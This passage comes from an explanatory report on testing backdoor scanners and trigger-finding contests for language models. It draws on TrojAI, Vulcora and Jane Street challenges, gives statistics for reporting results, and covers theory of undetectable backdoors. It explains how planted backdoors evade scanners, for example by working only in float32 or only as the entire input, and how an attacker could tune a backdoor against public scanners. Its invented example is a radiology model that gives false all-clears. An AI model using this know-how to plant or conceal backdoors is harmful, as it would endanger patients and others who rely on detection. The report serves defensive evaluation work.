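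|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 of 200 (2%) | 3 of 200 (1.5%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| "You are a doctor who never alarms patients" | 122 of 200 (61%) | 118 of 200 (59%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| "in one line" | 60 of 200 (30%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | 58 of 200 (29%) |
| "for the morning round" | 158 of 200 (79%) | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |

All three candidates look convincing when tested only on the suspect model. But the instruction never to alarm patients works almost as well on the base model, so its effect is role-play, as in Kruger's case. The effect is (61 − 2) − (59 − 1.5) = 1.5 percentage points larger on the suspect model, with a margin of error of about 10.

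The phrase "in one line" has an excess of 26.5 points over the base model, so a tester without a decoy would probably accept it. Its excess over the decoy is only 1 point. The decoy had the same extra training without the backdoor, so that training probably taught both models to leave out the treatment when they keep a summary short. This omission is a serious fault in a medical product, but it isn't the planted backdoor.

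Only "for the morning round" has a large excess over both models, 76 points with a margin of about 7. Near misses can show which parts of the phrase matter. If "morning round" alone works 78% of the time and "for the evening round" only 3%, "for the" contributes little and "morning" is essential. If "for the morning meeting" also works half the time, the model reacts to a wider family of phrases, which the report should describe.

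The Jane Street entrants had no decoys. The other large models were a partial substitute because they shared a base, but each had its own backdoor and perhaps its own side effects. The hospital is even worse off, because if the vendor names the base model, the hospital can detect behavior inherited from it but can't tell a backdoor from a side effect of honest training. The test would still be worth running, because a model that gives false all-clears for either reason should not be used.

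Even a claimed trigger that passes every step may not be the planted one, as zxsimon's result suggests. The behaviour it produces can help show whether it was planted. saladino93's model worked out the next Game of Life board when given only dots and O's, which could hardly have been an accident. Endless repetition of "REF" is much weaker evidence, because language models sometimes get stuck in loops.

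### Should a different working input count?

Suppose the planted trigger in the radiology model is "for the morning round", and an entrant submits a string of odd tokens that also produces the false all-clear. The entrant gets no credit under an exact-match rule, but does under a functional-credit rule, because the string sets off the planted behaviour.

An exact match is easy to judge, and outsiders can check it against the organisers' commitment. Requiring one also prevents entrants from winning with role-play or a jailbreak. Entrants with access to the weights can often use a search program to find odd tokens that force a known target text but reveal nothing about the backdoor, as the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge showed. The hospital couldn't use such tokens to search its old requests for affected patients. The SaTML image contest required entrants to identify its secret triggers. MIT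 CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* offers $1,000 for each trigger, shared among those who identified it correctly.

On the other hand, entrants can learn only what is in the model. If the model treats 15 digits of pi much like any other mention of pi, analysis can't reveal that the makers had those digits in mind. An exact-match rule would then reward lucky guesses about the makers' intentions. If the entrant's figure of eight in 1,200 is right, the rule would also reject a question about pi that works well and accept a string of digits that almost never works. Some backdoors have no single string to match. Any suitable board sets off the Game of Life model, and there are 512 different three-by-three boards alone.

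Functional credit also suits a model's owner, who needs to know about every input that causes harm. An attacker who discovers that "morning meeting" works can exploit it, even if the vendor's saboteur chose "morning round" as the trigger.

Some organisers design the behaviour so that entrants can recognise success themselves. According to the launch post that ArianVR shared for Vulcora, winning is "self-verifying". Vulcora's teaching model outputs an open confession when given its trigger sentence, so an entrant who got a similar confession from another model would presumably know what it meant. Such behaviour makes claims easier to check but is less like that of a real backdoor, which an attacker would want to keep inconspicuous.

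Organisers can give both kinds of credit, as long as they announce the rules in advance and report the two results separately. The main prize could go to anyone who names the planted trigger or describes its family correctly. A smaller prize could go to anyone who submits an input that produces the planted behaviour on at least half of a set of new prompts, but on no more than 5% of them with the base model and the decoys. In the invented example, "for the morning round" would pass this second test even if the organisers had planted a slightly different phrase, and the other two candidates would fail.

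An input that causes some other harmful behaviour shouldn't win either prize, but organisers should publish it along with how often it causes that behaviour on each model. Before publishing it, they should try it on the base model. If it works there too, the problem affects everyone who uses that model, and organisers need to tell its developers before releasing the contest results.

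## What the scores can support and how to report them

In July 2026, Vulcora released seven small language models and offered $51,200 to anyone who could find the trigger hidden in one of them. Of the other six, one was a teaching model with a published trigger and five were decoys. Vulcora announced the contest on 15 July and ended the bounty on 20 July. At the launch, it reported that it had run existing scanners on the models and that no scanner had detected the hidden backdoor.

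Vulcora's *protora-mbd-challenge-6* describes the backdoor in one of the six sealed models. The trigger makes the model state a falsehood in its maker's name, but only if the entire input is the exact trigger. The model also has to run in float32, a format that stores each parameter in 32 bits, because the rounding in shorter formats breaks the backdoor.

The company appears to have published the answer on 21 July, as promised. The profile of Vulcora lists an article from that day whose title calls the backdoored model the "least suspicious model of the seven". The profile does not name a winner, and it is unclear whether anyone earned the bounty.

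Vulcora built the models, chose the scanners, ran them and announced the result, while advertising its own detection work. Its commitment prevented it from changing the trigger but didn't cover the scanner comparison, so the company could have chosen the tools or their settings after seeing the scores. There is no sign that it did, but readers of the launch announcement couldn't check, because it left out the scanners' names, settings and scores. Vulcora did offer to run any scanner that readers suggested, and it admitted that it couldn't recover such a trigger itself.

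People often load language models in a 16-bit format to save memory, but this backdoor doesn't work in that format. If any of the scanners loaded the model that way, "clean" was arguably the right answer. The trigger also works only when it is the entire input. Microsoft's scanner, for example, tests each candidate trigger by putting it in front of ordinary prompts, so this one would fail the test even if the scanner had found it. A buyer would still count that as a miss, but knowing the cause would help.

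The teaching model could have served as a positive control. Vulcora's *Witness it* gives the code that makes this model produce its confession, and that code also requires float32. If a scanner flagged the teaching model but missed the hidden backdoor, the difference between the two would be worth investigating.

The file sizes raise another doubt, because Vulcora gives about 861 MB for each model, while 135 million parameters at four bytes each would take up only about 540 MB. The company may have added parameters to all seven models. The extra size wouldn't help an entrant tell the models apart, but a buyer who compared any of them with the published base model would notice it.

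### What one backdoored model can show

According to Vulcora's forum announcement, "a couple" of scanners ranked a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. In the company's launch post, ArianVR wrote "several". Another user replied to that post and called such a scanner "anti-correlated", meaning that its scores point in the wrong direction.

The ranking doesn't show this. If a scanner gives the six sealed models random scores, the backdoored one has a one in six chance of ranking first. The other five times, at least one decoy ranks above it, so a scanner that is merely useless will usually produce the result that the reply describes.

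The number of scanners is also missing, and it could reverse the conclusion. If Vulcora ran eight and only two ranked a decoy higher, the scanners did much better than chance, since six or seven of eight scanners guessing at random would do so. If it ran only two, the result is what we would expect from guessing. Ties also complicate the comparison, because a scanner that gives every model the same score ranks no decoy higher.

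Last place is also weak evidence. A scanner that ranks models at random puts the backdoored model last of seven one time in seven. With five such scanners, there is a better than even chance that at least one does. If the scanners examine similar features of the models, their results aren't independent, because one odd decoy can distort all their rankings.

Organisers would need many backdoored models and a ROC-AUC clearly below 0.5 to show that a scanner is anti-correlated. Vulcora's set couldn't prove that a scanner works either, because a random scanner would rank the one backdoored model first one time in six. If three of the six sealed models had held backdoors, a random scanner would have ranked those three highest only one time in 20. With a single backdoored model, organisers need 19 decoys to make a lucky first place that rare.

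One model is enough to refute a claim that a scanner catches every backdoor. If the settings were sound, Vulcora found a construction that several scanners miss. The reply's practical worry holds even without any anti-correlation, because a hospital that scans its radiology model with a tool that can't detect the backdoor will trust the model more than it should.

### How many models a rate needs

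Suppose a scanner flags none of the clean models in a test. Its true false positive rate could still be well above zero. If that rate is f, the chance of no false alarms on n clean models is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean models, none flagged | 95% upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 5 (Vulcora's decoys) | 45% |
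| 13 (Microsoft's own test of its scanner) | 21% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

For more than about 30 models, 3/n is close enough. If there is a single false alarm, the organisers need considerably more clean models, about 470, to show a false-alarm rate below 1%.

Reese and colleagues list TrojAI test sets ranging from 12 models, in a language-model round, to 504, in a round on classifying text sentiment. If half of each set was clean, a scanner with no false alarms would have an upper bound on its false positive rate of 39% in the smallest set and 1.2% in the largest. So even the largest set was slightly too small to show a false positive rate below 1%.

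Detection rates are uncertain too. Microsoft's scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the fixed-sentence backdoor, or 88%, but the 95% interval (the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well) runs from about 74% to 95%. DFBScanner's false positive rate of 0.95% comes from two false alarms on 210 clean models, so its true rate on such models could be above 3%.

Some contests provide even less evidence. MIT CSAIL's image contest scored entrants on only four secret triggers, so even the gap between the best entries (four correct) and the weakest (one) could be luck. If two entrants made four attempts each and their five correct guesses fell at random among the eight attempts, the split would be four to one about one time in seven. An entrant with four out of four can claim, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 47% on similar triggers.

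These calculations assume that each model is a separate piece of evidence. If organisers make 300 clean models from one base model with one training recipe, a scanner that happens to work well on that base model will score well on all 300. The same problem affects tools that check prompts. The LoRAScan evaluation used 12,475 clean prompts but only 75 adapters, and results for prompts sent to the same adapter tend to be correlated. A report should give the number of models, base models and training recipes as well as the number of prompts.

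When two scanners run on the same models, only the models on which they disagree help show which is better. Suppose scanner A catches 90 of 100 backdoored radiology models, scanner B catches 84, and 82 of those are caught by both. Then A caught eight that B missed, and B caught two that A missed. If the scanners were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so A's lead of six percentage points is weak evidence that it is better. Readers can't make this check if the organisers publish only the two totals.

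### How common backdoors are

Organisers often put backdoors into about half their models. Among the models that hospitals buy, the share is probably far smaller, and this changes how much an alarm means. The share of alarms that are correct is

d · b / (d · b + f · (1 − b))

where d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and b the share of models with a backdoor.

Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, half of them backdoored, it raises 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms are correct. If only 10 of the 10,000 are backdoored, the same scanner raises nine correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

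The next table gives the share of correct alarms for this detection rate and three false positive rates.

| Models with a backdoor | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 8% | 47% |

The operator of a model repository would probably need a false-alarm rate near the one in the right-hand column, or the staff would spend nearly all their time on false alarms. To show a rate of 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. TrojAI produced three times that many clean models, but they were spread over 27 datasets, from malware detectors to game-playing models.

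Nobody knows what share of models in real use are backdoored. TrojAI's researchers saw no hidden triggers in the wild, which suggests that the share is small. Organisers should therefore report the detection rate and the false positive rate separately. If they also report the share of alarms that are correct, they should do so for several assumed shares of backdoored models. A figure of 95% from a test in which half the models are backdoored would badly mislead a hospital if far fewer of the models it checks are backdoored.

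An alarm is still informative. The scanner in the example flags a backdoored model 18 times as often as a clean one (90% against 5%). If the hospital's security officer initially put the chance of a backdoor at one in 1,000, an alarm raises it to about one in 57. That is enough to justify delaying use of the radiology model and running more tests, but far from enough to accuse the vendor. A second alarm, from an equally good scanner, would raise the chance to about one in four if the two scanners' errors were independent, but they may not be, because the same harmless stock phrase could set off both.

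A clean verdict lowers the chance of a backdoor to about one in 9,500, but only for backdoors like those in the test. If the attacker used a construction that the scanner never detects, as Vulcora reports for its own construction, a clean verdict barely changes the chance.

### Accuracy, cross-entropy, ROC-AUC and detection rate

Accuracy is the share of models that a scanner classifies correctly. It is easy to understand but depends heavily on the mix of clean and backdoored models. A program that labels every model clean classifies five of Vulcora's six sealed models correctly, an accuracy of 83%. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the same program's accuracy is 99.9%.

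TrojAI at first scored scanners mainly by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Reese and colleagues write that the programme later switched to ROC-AUC to focus on how well scanners separate backdoored from clean models. Under cross-entropy, teams also lost points when their probabilities didn't match how often the scanner was right (poor calibration).

The final report gives both measures for one method, which the ICSI team used in seven rounds. The method calculates statistics from a model's weights and feeds them to a classifier.

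| TrojAI round | Type of model | ROC-AUC (higher is better) | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14 | Game playing | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15 | Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16 | Game playing | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 |

In round 18, the method's cross-entropy was worse than the 0.69 that guessing would give, but it still usually ranked backdoored models above clean ones (ROC-AUC 0.72). Reese and colleagues attribute the poor cross-entropy to occasional misclassifications made with high confidence. The method ranked models equally well in rounds 15 and 16, but its cross-entropy was more than twice as high in round 16.

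Which measure to use depends on what the user does with the score. A repository operator who wants to know which models to inspect first needs only a good ranking, so ROC-AUC is suitable. A security officer who reads 0.95 as a 95% chance of a backdoor needs well-calibrated probabilities, which cross-entropy rewards. But those probabilities are calibrated to the share of backdoored models in the test. If half the test models had backdoors, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that a model has one. Where only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the same evidence gives a chance of about 2%.

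ROC-AUC has a weakness of its own. It averages over all possible cutoffs, including those with far too many false alarms for practical use. Suppose two scanners each examine 100 backdoored and 100 clean radiology models:

- Scanner C gives 50 of the backdoored models higher scores than any clean model. It can't tell the other 50 from the clean ones.
- Scanner D gives 50 of the clean models lower scores than any backdoored model. It can't tell the other 50 from the backdoored ones.

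Tools C and D both have a ROC-AUC of about 0.75. If the user accepts one false alarm per 100 clean models, C detects about 50 of every 100 backdoored models and D detects about two. D is better for a user who wants to clear some models for use without missing a backdoor, because it can safely clear half the clean ones. C can't safely clear any, because half the backdoored models score just like clean ones.

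The detection rate at a fixed false positive rate shows this difference. The organisers choose a tolerable false positive rate, such as 1%, set the cutoff on clean practice models and report how many backdoored models the scanner catches. They should also report the false positive rate on the test models, which may be higher than planned. This measure needs many clean models. With 100 practice models, the cutoff for a 1% rate depends entirely on the one or two highest scores, and a different 100 could move it considerably.

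A sensible report would include ROC-AUC, the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, and the score of every model so that readers can calculate other measures. As NIST warns, the scores would still apply only to the dataset used. ICSI's method, for example, had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in two malware rounds and 0.72 in another.

### A reporting template

NIST's leaderboard is a useful starting point. For each submission, it lists the cross-entropy with a 95% interval, ROC-AUC, running time and any errors in starting the software or reading its output. It also lists the Brier score, the average squared gap between the scanner's probability and the truth, which penalises confident mistakes less than cross-entropy does.

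NIST's main results table shows only each team's best submission, but a second table lists every submission, so readers can see how many attempts a team needed. Organisers who publish only a winners' table should at least add each team's number of attempts.

The template below adds what a buyer would need to know. The last column describes a hypothetical test of one scanner on 110 radiology models.

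| Item | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Number of backdoored and clean models, base models, how the organisers made them | 50 backdoored and 60 clean models from three base models; the clean ones had the same extra training without the backdoor |
| Access | Everything the scanner or entrant received | Weights and 20 ordinary prompts; no base model and no target text |
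| Settings | Code version, number format, all settings, how and when the organisers set the cutoff | Version 1.2 in float32 at default settings; cutoff set on 100 clean practice models before the test |
| Budget | Computing time, hardware, number of attempts | One hour per model on one graphics card; one attempt |
| Results by backdoor type | Detections for each kind of trigger and behaviour | Rare word: 25 of 25. Everyday phrase: 20 of 25 |
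| False alarms | Number and share of clean models flagged | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Intervals | A 95% interval for every rate | Rare word: 87–100%. Everyday phrase: 61–91%. False alarms: 2–14% |
| Failures | Crashes, time-outs and unsuitable models, and how the organisers counted them | Two time-outs on everyday-phrase models, counted as misses |
| Conflicts of interest | Who made the models, ran the tools and paid for the work, and what they sell | A university did all three and sells no scanner; the scanner's developers checked the installation |
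| Raw data | The scanner's score for every model, with the true label once the test is over | Published with the report |

The results by type are more useful than the overall detection rate of 90%, which depends on how many models of each type the organisers chose to include. If they had included 40 models with rare words and ten with everyday phrases, the same scanner would have caught about 96%. A hospital mainly worried about everyday phrases should use the 80% detection rate for that type, although with only 25 such models the interval is wide.

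Organisers who test repairs should also publish each component of any combined score. On TrojAI's leaderboard for repairing language models, the top two entries had nearly equal fidelity, 0.52 and 0.51. The trigger still worked 66% of the time on average in the top entry's repaired models, compared with 59% in the runner-up's, but the top entry's models scored 58% on the MMLU exam and the runner-up's scored 52%. A hospital might well prefer the runner-up because the trigger worked less often, and the fidelity scores alone wouldn't show that difference.

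Declaring a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, so an organiser with something to sell can ask somebody else to run the comparison, or publish enough for others to repeat it. Anyone can still repeat Vulcora's scanner tests if the models remain online. A public answer makes it easy for a person to cheat, but a scanner at its default settings gives the same score whether or not its operator knows the answer. The operator can use the published checksums to confirm that the files are unchanged.

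### Wording a hit, a miss and an unsolved challenge

A report of a hit should give the counts, the false alarms and the kind of backdoor. For the invented radiology test, it could read:

> The scanner flagged 45 of 50 backdoored models (90%; 95% interval 79–96%) and 3 of 60 clean ones (5%; 2–14%). It caught every backdoor triggered by a rare word and 20 of the 25 triggered by an everyday phrase.

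"Flagged" is more accurate than "found the backdoor in", because some correct alarms happen by chance. A scanner that flags 5% of all models at random would flag two or three of these 50. If the scanner also returned triggers, the report should include how many of them worked on new prompts.

Readers can easily take a miss for a general failure of the tool, or of all tools. Vulcora's forum announcement had the headline claim "current scanners miss it", which covers far more scanners than anyone could have run. A report on a single missed backdoor could instead read:

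The scanner failed to flag the one backdoored model, whose trigger works only when it is the entire input. At the same settings, it had flagged 18 of 20 control models with fixed trigger phrases. The scanner can therefore miss backdoors of this kind, but we can't estimate how often from one model.

The result for the control models tells readers that a faulty installation is an unlikely cause.

If nobody solves a challenge, the report should say who tried, for how long and with what access. tushard summarises Jane Street's results for its two unsolved models, which suggest this wording:

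By the closing date, none of roughly 100 entrants had fully identified the backdoor in the second or third large model. Entrants had the weights and limited remote access. Jane Street did not disclose the triggers with the results, so outsiders can't judge how close anyone came.

The word "fully" is needed because an entrant may have found part of a trigger or shown that a model was suspicious without explaining why. Calling these backdoors undetectable would also be wrong, because entrants had to identify the trigger and the behaviour, and a scanner might be able to flag both models without identifying either.

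Serious attempts are often hard to count. Vulcora's page for one of its sealed models showed 1,191 downloads in a month, but some of the people who downloaded it may never have searched for the trigger, and automated programs download models too. Organisers can ask entrants to register, or invite them to send a short account of what they tried, including what failed.

A failure is also less surprising when the search is harder. Vulcora's published teaching trigger has 13 words. If the hidden one was as long and used only 5,000 common words, there were about 10⁴⁸ possible sentences, and a near miss would have produced no reaction to guide the search. A bounty left unclaimed after less than a week would then be weak evidence of how well people can find ordinary backdoors, which often respond to parts of their trigger. Organisers should also publish how reliably the planted trigger works, because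 entrants may fail if it hardly ever works. One entrant's test suggested that this was true of Jane Street's trigger, 15 digits of pi.

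## How far results carry over to other models

A scanner's score measures how well it did on the organisers' models. A hospital's security officer, however, may need to check a single radiology model of unknown history, from a vendor whose staff may have tampered with it. Nobody can directly measure how well a scanner would do in that situation, because so few real backdoored models have been found. But researchers can change the test models in some respect and see how much the score falls. TrojAI's test team did this in two studies, one with models from other rounds and one with weaker backdoors.

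### Older scanners on newer models

In the first study, Reese and colleagues took the scanners that teams had submitted to three image-classification rounds, round 2 (August 2020), round 3 (December 2020) and round 4 (February 2021), and ran each scanner on the models from the other two rounds. They couldn't test the scanners on other kinds of model, because a scanner built for image classifiers doesn't run on an object detector or a text model.

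They published the results, measured by cross-entropy loss, as heat maps. The table summarises how they describe the three teams with successful scanners.

| Team | Scanner built for | On round 2 models | On round 3 models | On round 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Round 2 | Good | Slight success | Poor |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Round 3 | Good for several entries | Good | No entry did well |
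| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Round 4 | Good for some entries | Reasonable for some entries | Good |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | Round 2 | Good | Slight success | Slight success |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | Round 3 | A little better than ARM-UCSD | A little worse than ARM-UCSD | A little better than ARM-UCSD |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | Round 4 | Not good | Not good | Good |
| ARM-UCSD | Round 3 | Poor | Good | Poor |

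Perspecta-PurdueRutgers handled a wider range of models each time, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme. But the improvement was mostly on older models. By February 2021 the team had already worked on the kinds of model used in rounds 2 and 3, so those rounds tested its newest scanner on familiar kinds of model.

The hospital needs a scanner to work in the other direction, on a backdoor that may be newer than the scanner. Results in that direction were much worse. Scanners from round 2 had slight success at best on later models, and none of Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's round 3 entries did well on round 4, only two months later. The later models were still image classifiers from the same organisers, and a vendor's model could easily differ more from the ones a scanner was developed on.

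Some of the decline may reflect poor calibration rather than a failure to detect backdoors, and ROC-AUC would have helped to separate the two. The comparison also doesn't show which change between the rounds caused the decline.

Organisers who keep old scanners, as TrojAI did, can repeat this test with little extra work whenever they build a new set of models. They can run last year's scanners on the new set unchanged, before the developers have seen any practice models. That score would be more informative to a buyer than one a developer got after months of tuning.

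### Backdoors that work only some of the time

TrojAI included a backdoored model only if its trigger worked reliably, but an attacker may be satisfied with a less reliable trigger. If a trigger works 20% of the time and the attacker can try it 20 times, the chance of at least one success is about 99%. If the trigger phrase in the radiology model appears in 50 requests a day about patients who need treatment, a 20% success rate produces about ten false all-clears a day. Reese and colleagues note that a weaker backdoor also needs fewer poisoned examples and may leave fainter traces for a scanner to find.

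Reese and colleagues tested whether developers had fitted their scanners to strong backdoors, using models that had missed the threshold for two rounds. In the first, the question-answering round of August 2023, official models had to score above 0.75 on triggered questions. The rejected models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6, although they answered ordinary questions about as well as the official ones. The team ran every scanner submitted up to March 2024 on these models and the clean models from the original test. The median ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. Scanners with high original scores didn't lose noticeably more than the others, so the team concludes that the developers hadn't fitted them to strong backdoors.

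The second was round 19, the language-model round in which four teams' scanners had a perfect ROC-AUC. On the weaker models, those scanners gave very different results, and the worst did roughly as well as guessing.

This second result rests on only 12 weaker models. If they were compared with about six clean ones, a scanner that guessed at random would have a ROC-AUC between about 0.2 and 0.8 in 95% of cases, so the exact figures mean little. "Weaker" is also a broad category here, since a model qualified if none of its triggers had an attack success rate above 95%. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 1.0 to about 0.5.

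Reese and colleagues don't explain why the two rounds differed so much. One possible reason is the flaw in round 19 that made many models complete their own trigger or target text. A model that learned its backdoor less thoroughly may do this less reliably, which would leave a scanner that depends on it with nothing to find. In the question-answering round, the scanners may have picked up traces of the poisoned training that remain when the backdoor hardly works. Whatever the reason, a buyer can't assume that a scanner with a perfect score on reliable backdoors will also catch unreliable ones.

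### Three hundred models out of 900 million

Reese and colleagues analysed about 300 models from the February 2021 image round, or 0.00003% of the 900 million that the round's settings allowed. They couldn't have covered much more, because even the simpler models took five to ten hours each to train on a data-centre graphics card. At that rate, a single card would need at least half a million years to train the full set.

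Even a tiny percentage of models can be enough to estimate the scanner's average accuracy, just as pollsters question a thousand voters to learn about millions. If the 300 models were a random sample, they would give that average to within about six percentage points.

A high average score can hide a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Suppose a scanner always fails on one combination of settings that makes up 0.1% of the possible models. An attacker who discovers the combination can use it every time, yet a random sample of 300 models has a 74% chance of containing no such model. Even if the combination made up 1%, the sample would contain about three, and the scanner could miss them all and still have an excellent score.

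The 300 were not a random sample either. Reese and colleagues write that they would need to balance the set and train new models to be sure of their conclusions. And the 900 million covers only settings the organisers had thought of varying. Nobody can draw a random sample of the backdoors attackers might choose, because nobody has a list of them.

### How a real attacker's backdoor may differ

Backdoors planted for challenges share some features that a real one might lack. Organisers usually add them by fine-tuning a finished model. This is a fair imitation of an attacker who tampers with a public model, but a poorer one of an employee who adds poisoned examples to the data before the vendor first trains the model. In the employee's case, there is no clean base model to compare with, and months of ordinary training may follow the poisoning.

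Organisers also have a reason to choose backdoors that somebody can find, because they can't rank the scanners if all of them do no better than guessing. An attacker wants every scanner to fail, and can download the public ones and keep changing the backdoor until none of them detects it. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that many of TrojAI's early rounds used simple attacks and that they explored more advanced ones only to a limited extent.

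The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge included a track for backdoors designed to evade detection. Mazeika and colleagues report that entrants' backdoors evaded the existing scanners, but that new scanners then detected such backdoors almost perfectly. This result is encouraging for researchers, but the new scanners would not have helped a hospital much if it bought its model before they were available, because an attacker only has to evade the scanners in use at the time. It would therefore make sense for the hospital to keep the exact files of every model it has used and scan them again when better tools appear.

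Defenders of planted backdoors reasonably reply that missing one counts against a tool even if planted backdoors are easier to find than real ones. If a scanner misses a fixed trigger phrase that works 95% of the time, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtler backdoor. On this view, a bad score carries over to other models better than a good one does, and a challenge can at least protect buyers from useless tools.

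The reply depends on the planted backdoor being easy in the same way as a real one. A scanner might miss it because of a quirk that an attacker would have no reason to copy. This has happened with planted software bugs, which researchers could compare with real ones.

### What happened with planted software bugs

Software researchers had the same shortage of known cases when they wanted to test fuzzers, which are programs that feed huge numbers of altered inputs to other software and watch for crashes. *LAVA*, by Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, explains that without a collection of known bugs, neither the makers nor the users of such tools could measure how many bugs a tool missed or how often it raised a false alarm. Their system, also called LAVA, automatically inserts bugs into existing programs. Other researchers soon began comparing fuzzers on its bug sets, but *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*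 (2018) reported no known independent check of whether the bugs resembled real ones.

Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) carried out such a check in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, running eight fuzzers on 20 test programs for a total of more than 80 years of processor time. Sixteen of the programs came from Rode0day, a recurring public competition to find planted bugs, so the study is a fairly close parallel to a backdoor challenge.

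Together, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 bugs planted in the competition programs. Most of the bugs they missed were in a single image decoder, where some may have been impossible to trigger. Three of the 16 programs also contained at least 50 real bugs that people had already reported, and the fuzzers found none of them.

The result of zero exaggerates the difference between the real and planted bugs. Most of the real bugs corrupt memory without causing an obvious crash, and the experiment ran without the special memory checker needed to notice them. In tcpdump, a program for analysing network traffic, 17 of the bugs could appear only when the program was started with different options. Later, improved versions of two of the fuzzers found three of the four known bugs in another program, file, though never more than one in a 24-hour run. Bundt and colleagues do, however, have other evidence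 that the planted bugs were easier.

The most important evidence is how close the planted bugs were to code that fuzzers typically reach within an hour. In the three programs with known real bugs, Bundt and colleagues found that 172 of the 204 planted bugs were no more than one step from that code. To reach two of the real bugs in file, a fuzzer had to get through at least two further functions. LAVA places its bugs along a route that the program has already taken with a sample input, because otherwise nobody could be sure that the bugs can be triggered, but this also makes them easy to reach.

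The gap is also partly due to developers having fuzzed `file` continuously for years, so the easy real bugs were probably already gone, leaving those that fuzzers tend to miss.

The way LAVA builds its bugs also gave some tools a shortcut. Many of the bugs go off when part of the input equals a fixed number stored in the program. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found 15 of 861 planted bugs when it worked unaided. When the researchers gave it a list of the constants in each program, it found 655. A later version of LAVA was supposed to prevent this by combining three input values in conditions such as

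x · y − z = C

But some fuzzers simply set x and y to zero, which left the old problem of matching one number.

AFL's two results, 15 out of 861 bugs and 655, depend mostly on how LAVA builds its bugs. Bundt and colleagues write that real bugs seldom depend as directly on one exact number as LAVA's do. Both results are therefore weak evidence of how AFL would perform on real bugs. The self-completing text in TrojAI's round 19 gave some scanners a similar shortcut.

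Bundt and colleagues nevertheless want to keep planted bugs, because these are easy to produce in large numbers and can reveal particular strengths and weaknesses of a tool. They recommend modelling planted bugs more closely on real ones and spreading them more evenly through a program. Organisers of backdoor challenges could similarly spread their test cases across a range of triggers, behaviours and training methods. Modelling planted backdoors on real ones is much harder, because organisers have hardly any real backdoors to copy.

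The comparison is imperfect because real bugs are accidents, while real backdoors are deliberate. Organisers and attackers can use the same published methods, so a planted backdoor may resemble a real one more closely than a LAVA bug resembles a programmer's mistake. But an attacker, unlike a programmer who makes a mistake, may well be trying to fool the detection tool, which would make the gap between planted and real cases wider for backdoors than for bugs. Without a backdoor equivalent of the 50 known bugs to check against, nobody can say which effect is larger.

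### Backdoors that no practical scanner can detect

Better test sets and better scanners would not remove all doubt. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that under certain assumptions some backdoors are beyond the reach of any practical test. They call a backdoor undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

| P(D flags a backdoored model) − P(D flags a clean model) | is negligible

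"Efficient" means the test's running time doesn't become impractical as models get larger. "Negligible" means the difference is too small to notice in any realistic number of trials.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results about classifiers, which differ in what the defender can see. The first applies to any classifier, but the defender may only run the model on inputs. Like most of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to carry out but practically impossible to reverse. If they do exist, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers without the attacker's secret key. Reading the parameters doesn't help to find such an input either, though it might reveal that somebody has added something to the model.

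In the second result, the defender has full access, including to the parameters and training data, and still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. This holds only for two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of fixed, random weights. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, including some that underlie cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. The attacker needs to control only the random numbers used in training.

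Goldwasser and colleagues describe this second result as a proof of concept. They leave open whether such a backdoor could survive if the random weights were only a starting point for further training, as they are in a language model. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a defender who has the parameters cannot detect the backdoor, but only for the two simple designs. Their summary makes the broader claim that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under those assumptions.

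The theorems still affect how the security officer should read a clean scan. If a scanner flags 5% of clean models, it will also flag 5% of models with an undetectable backdoor, so a clean scan doesn't change the chance that a model has such a backdoor. No scanner, even one with a perfect challenge score, can therefore certify that a model has no backdoor of any kind. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must accept some risk.

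One defence that works without detection is to average a classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input, so that a small change by the attacker no longer has much effect. This works only if the attacker's changes are smaller than the defender's, and an attacker who knows the defender's setting can plan around it.

A newer paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), shows a limit on attackers who influence the model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. Such an attacker has a rule for which inputs count as triggered, and the model learns the rule from a number of labelled examples. Anyone with equally many examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that applies the rule just as accurately. So if a rule is too hard for a defender to learn from examples, it is also too hard for the attacker to plant this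 way.

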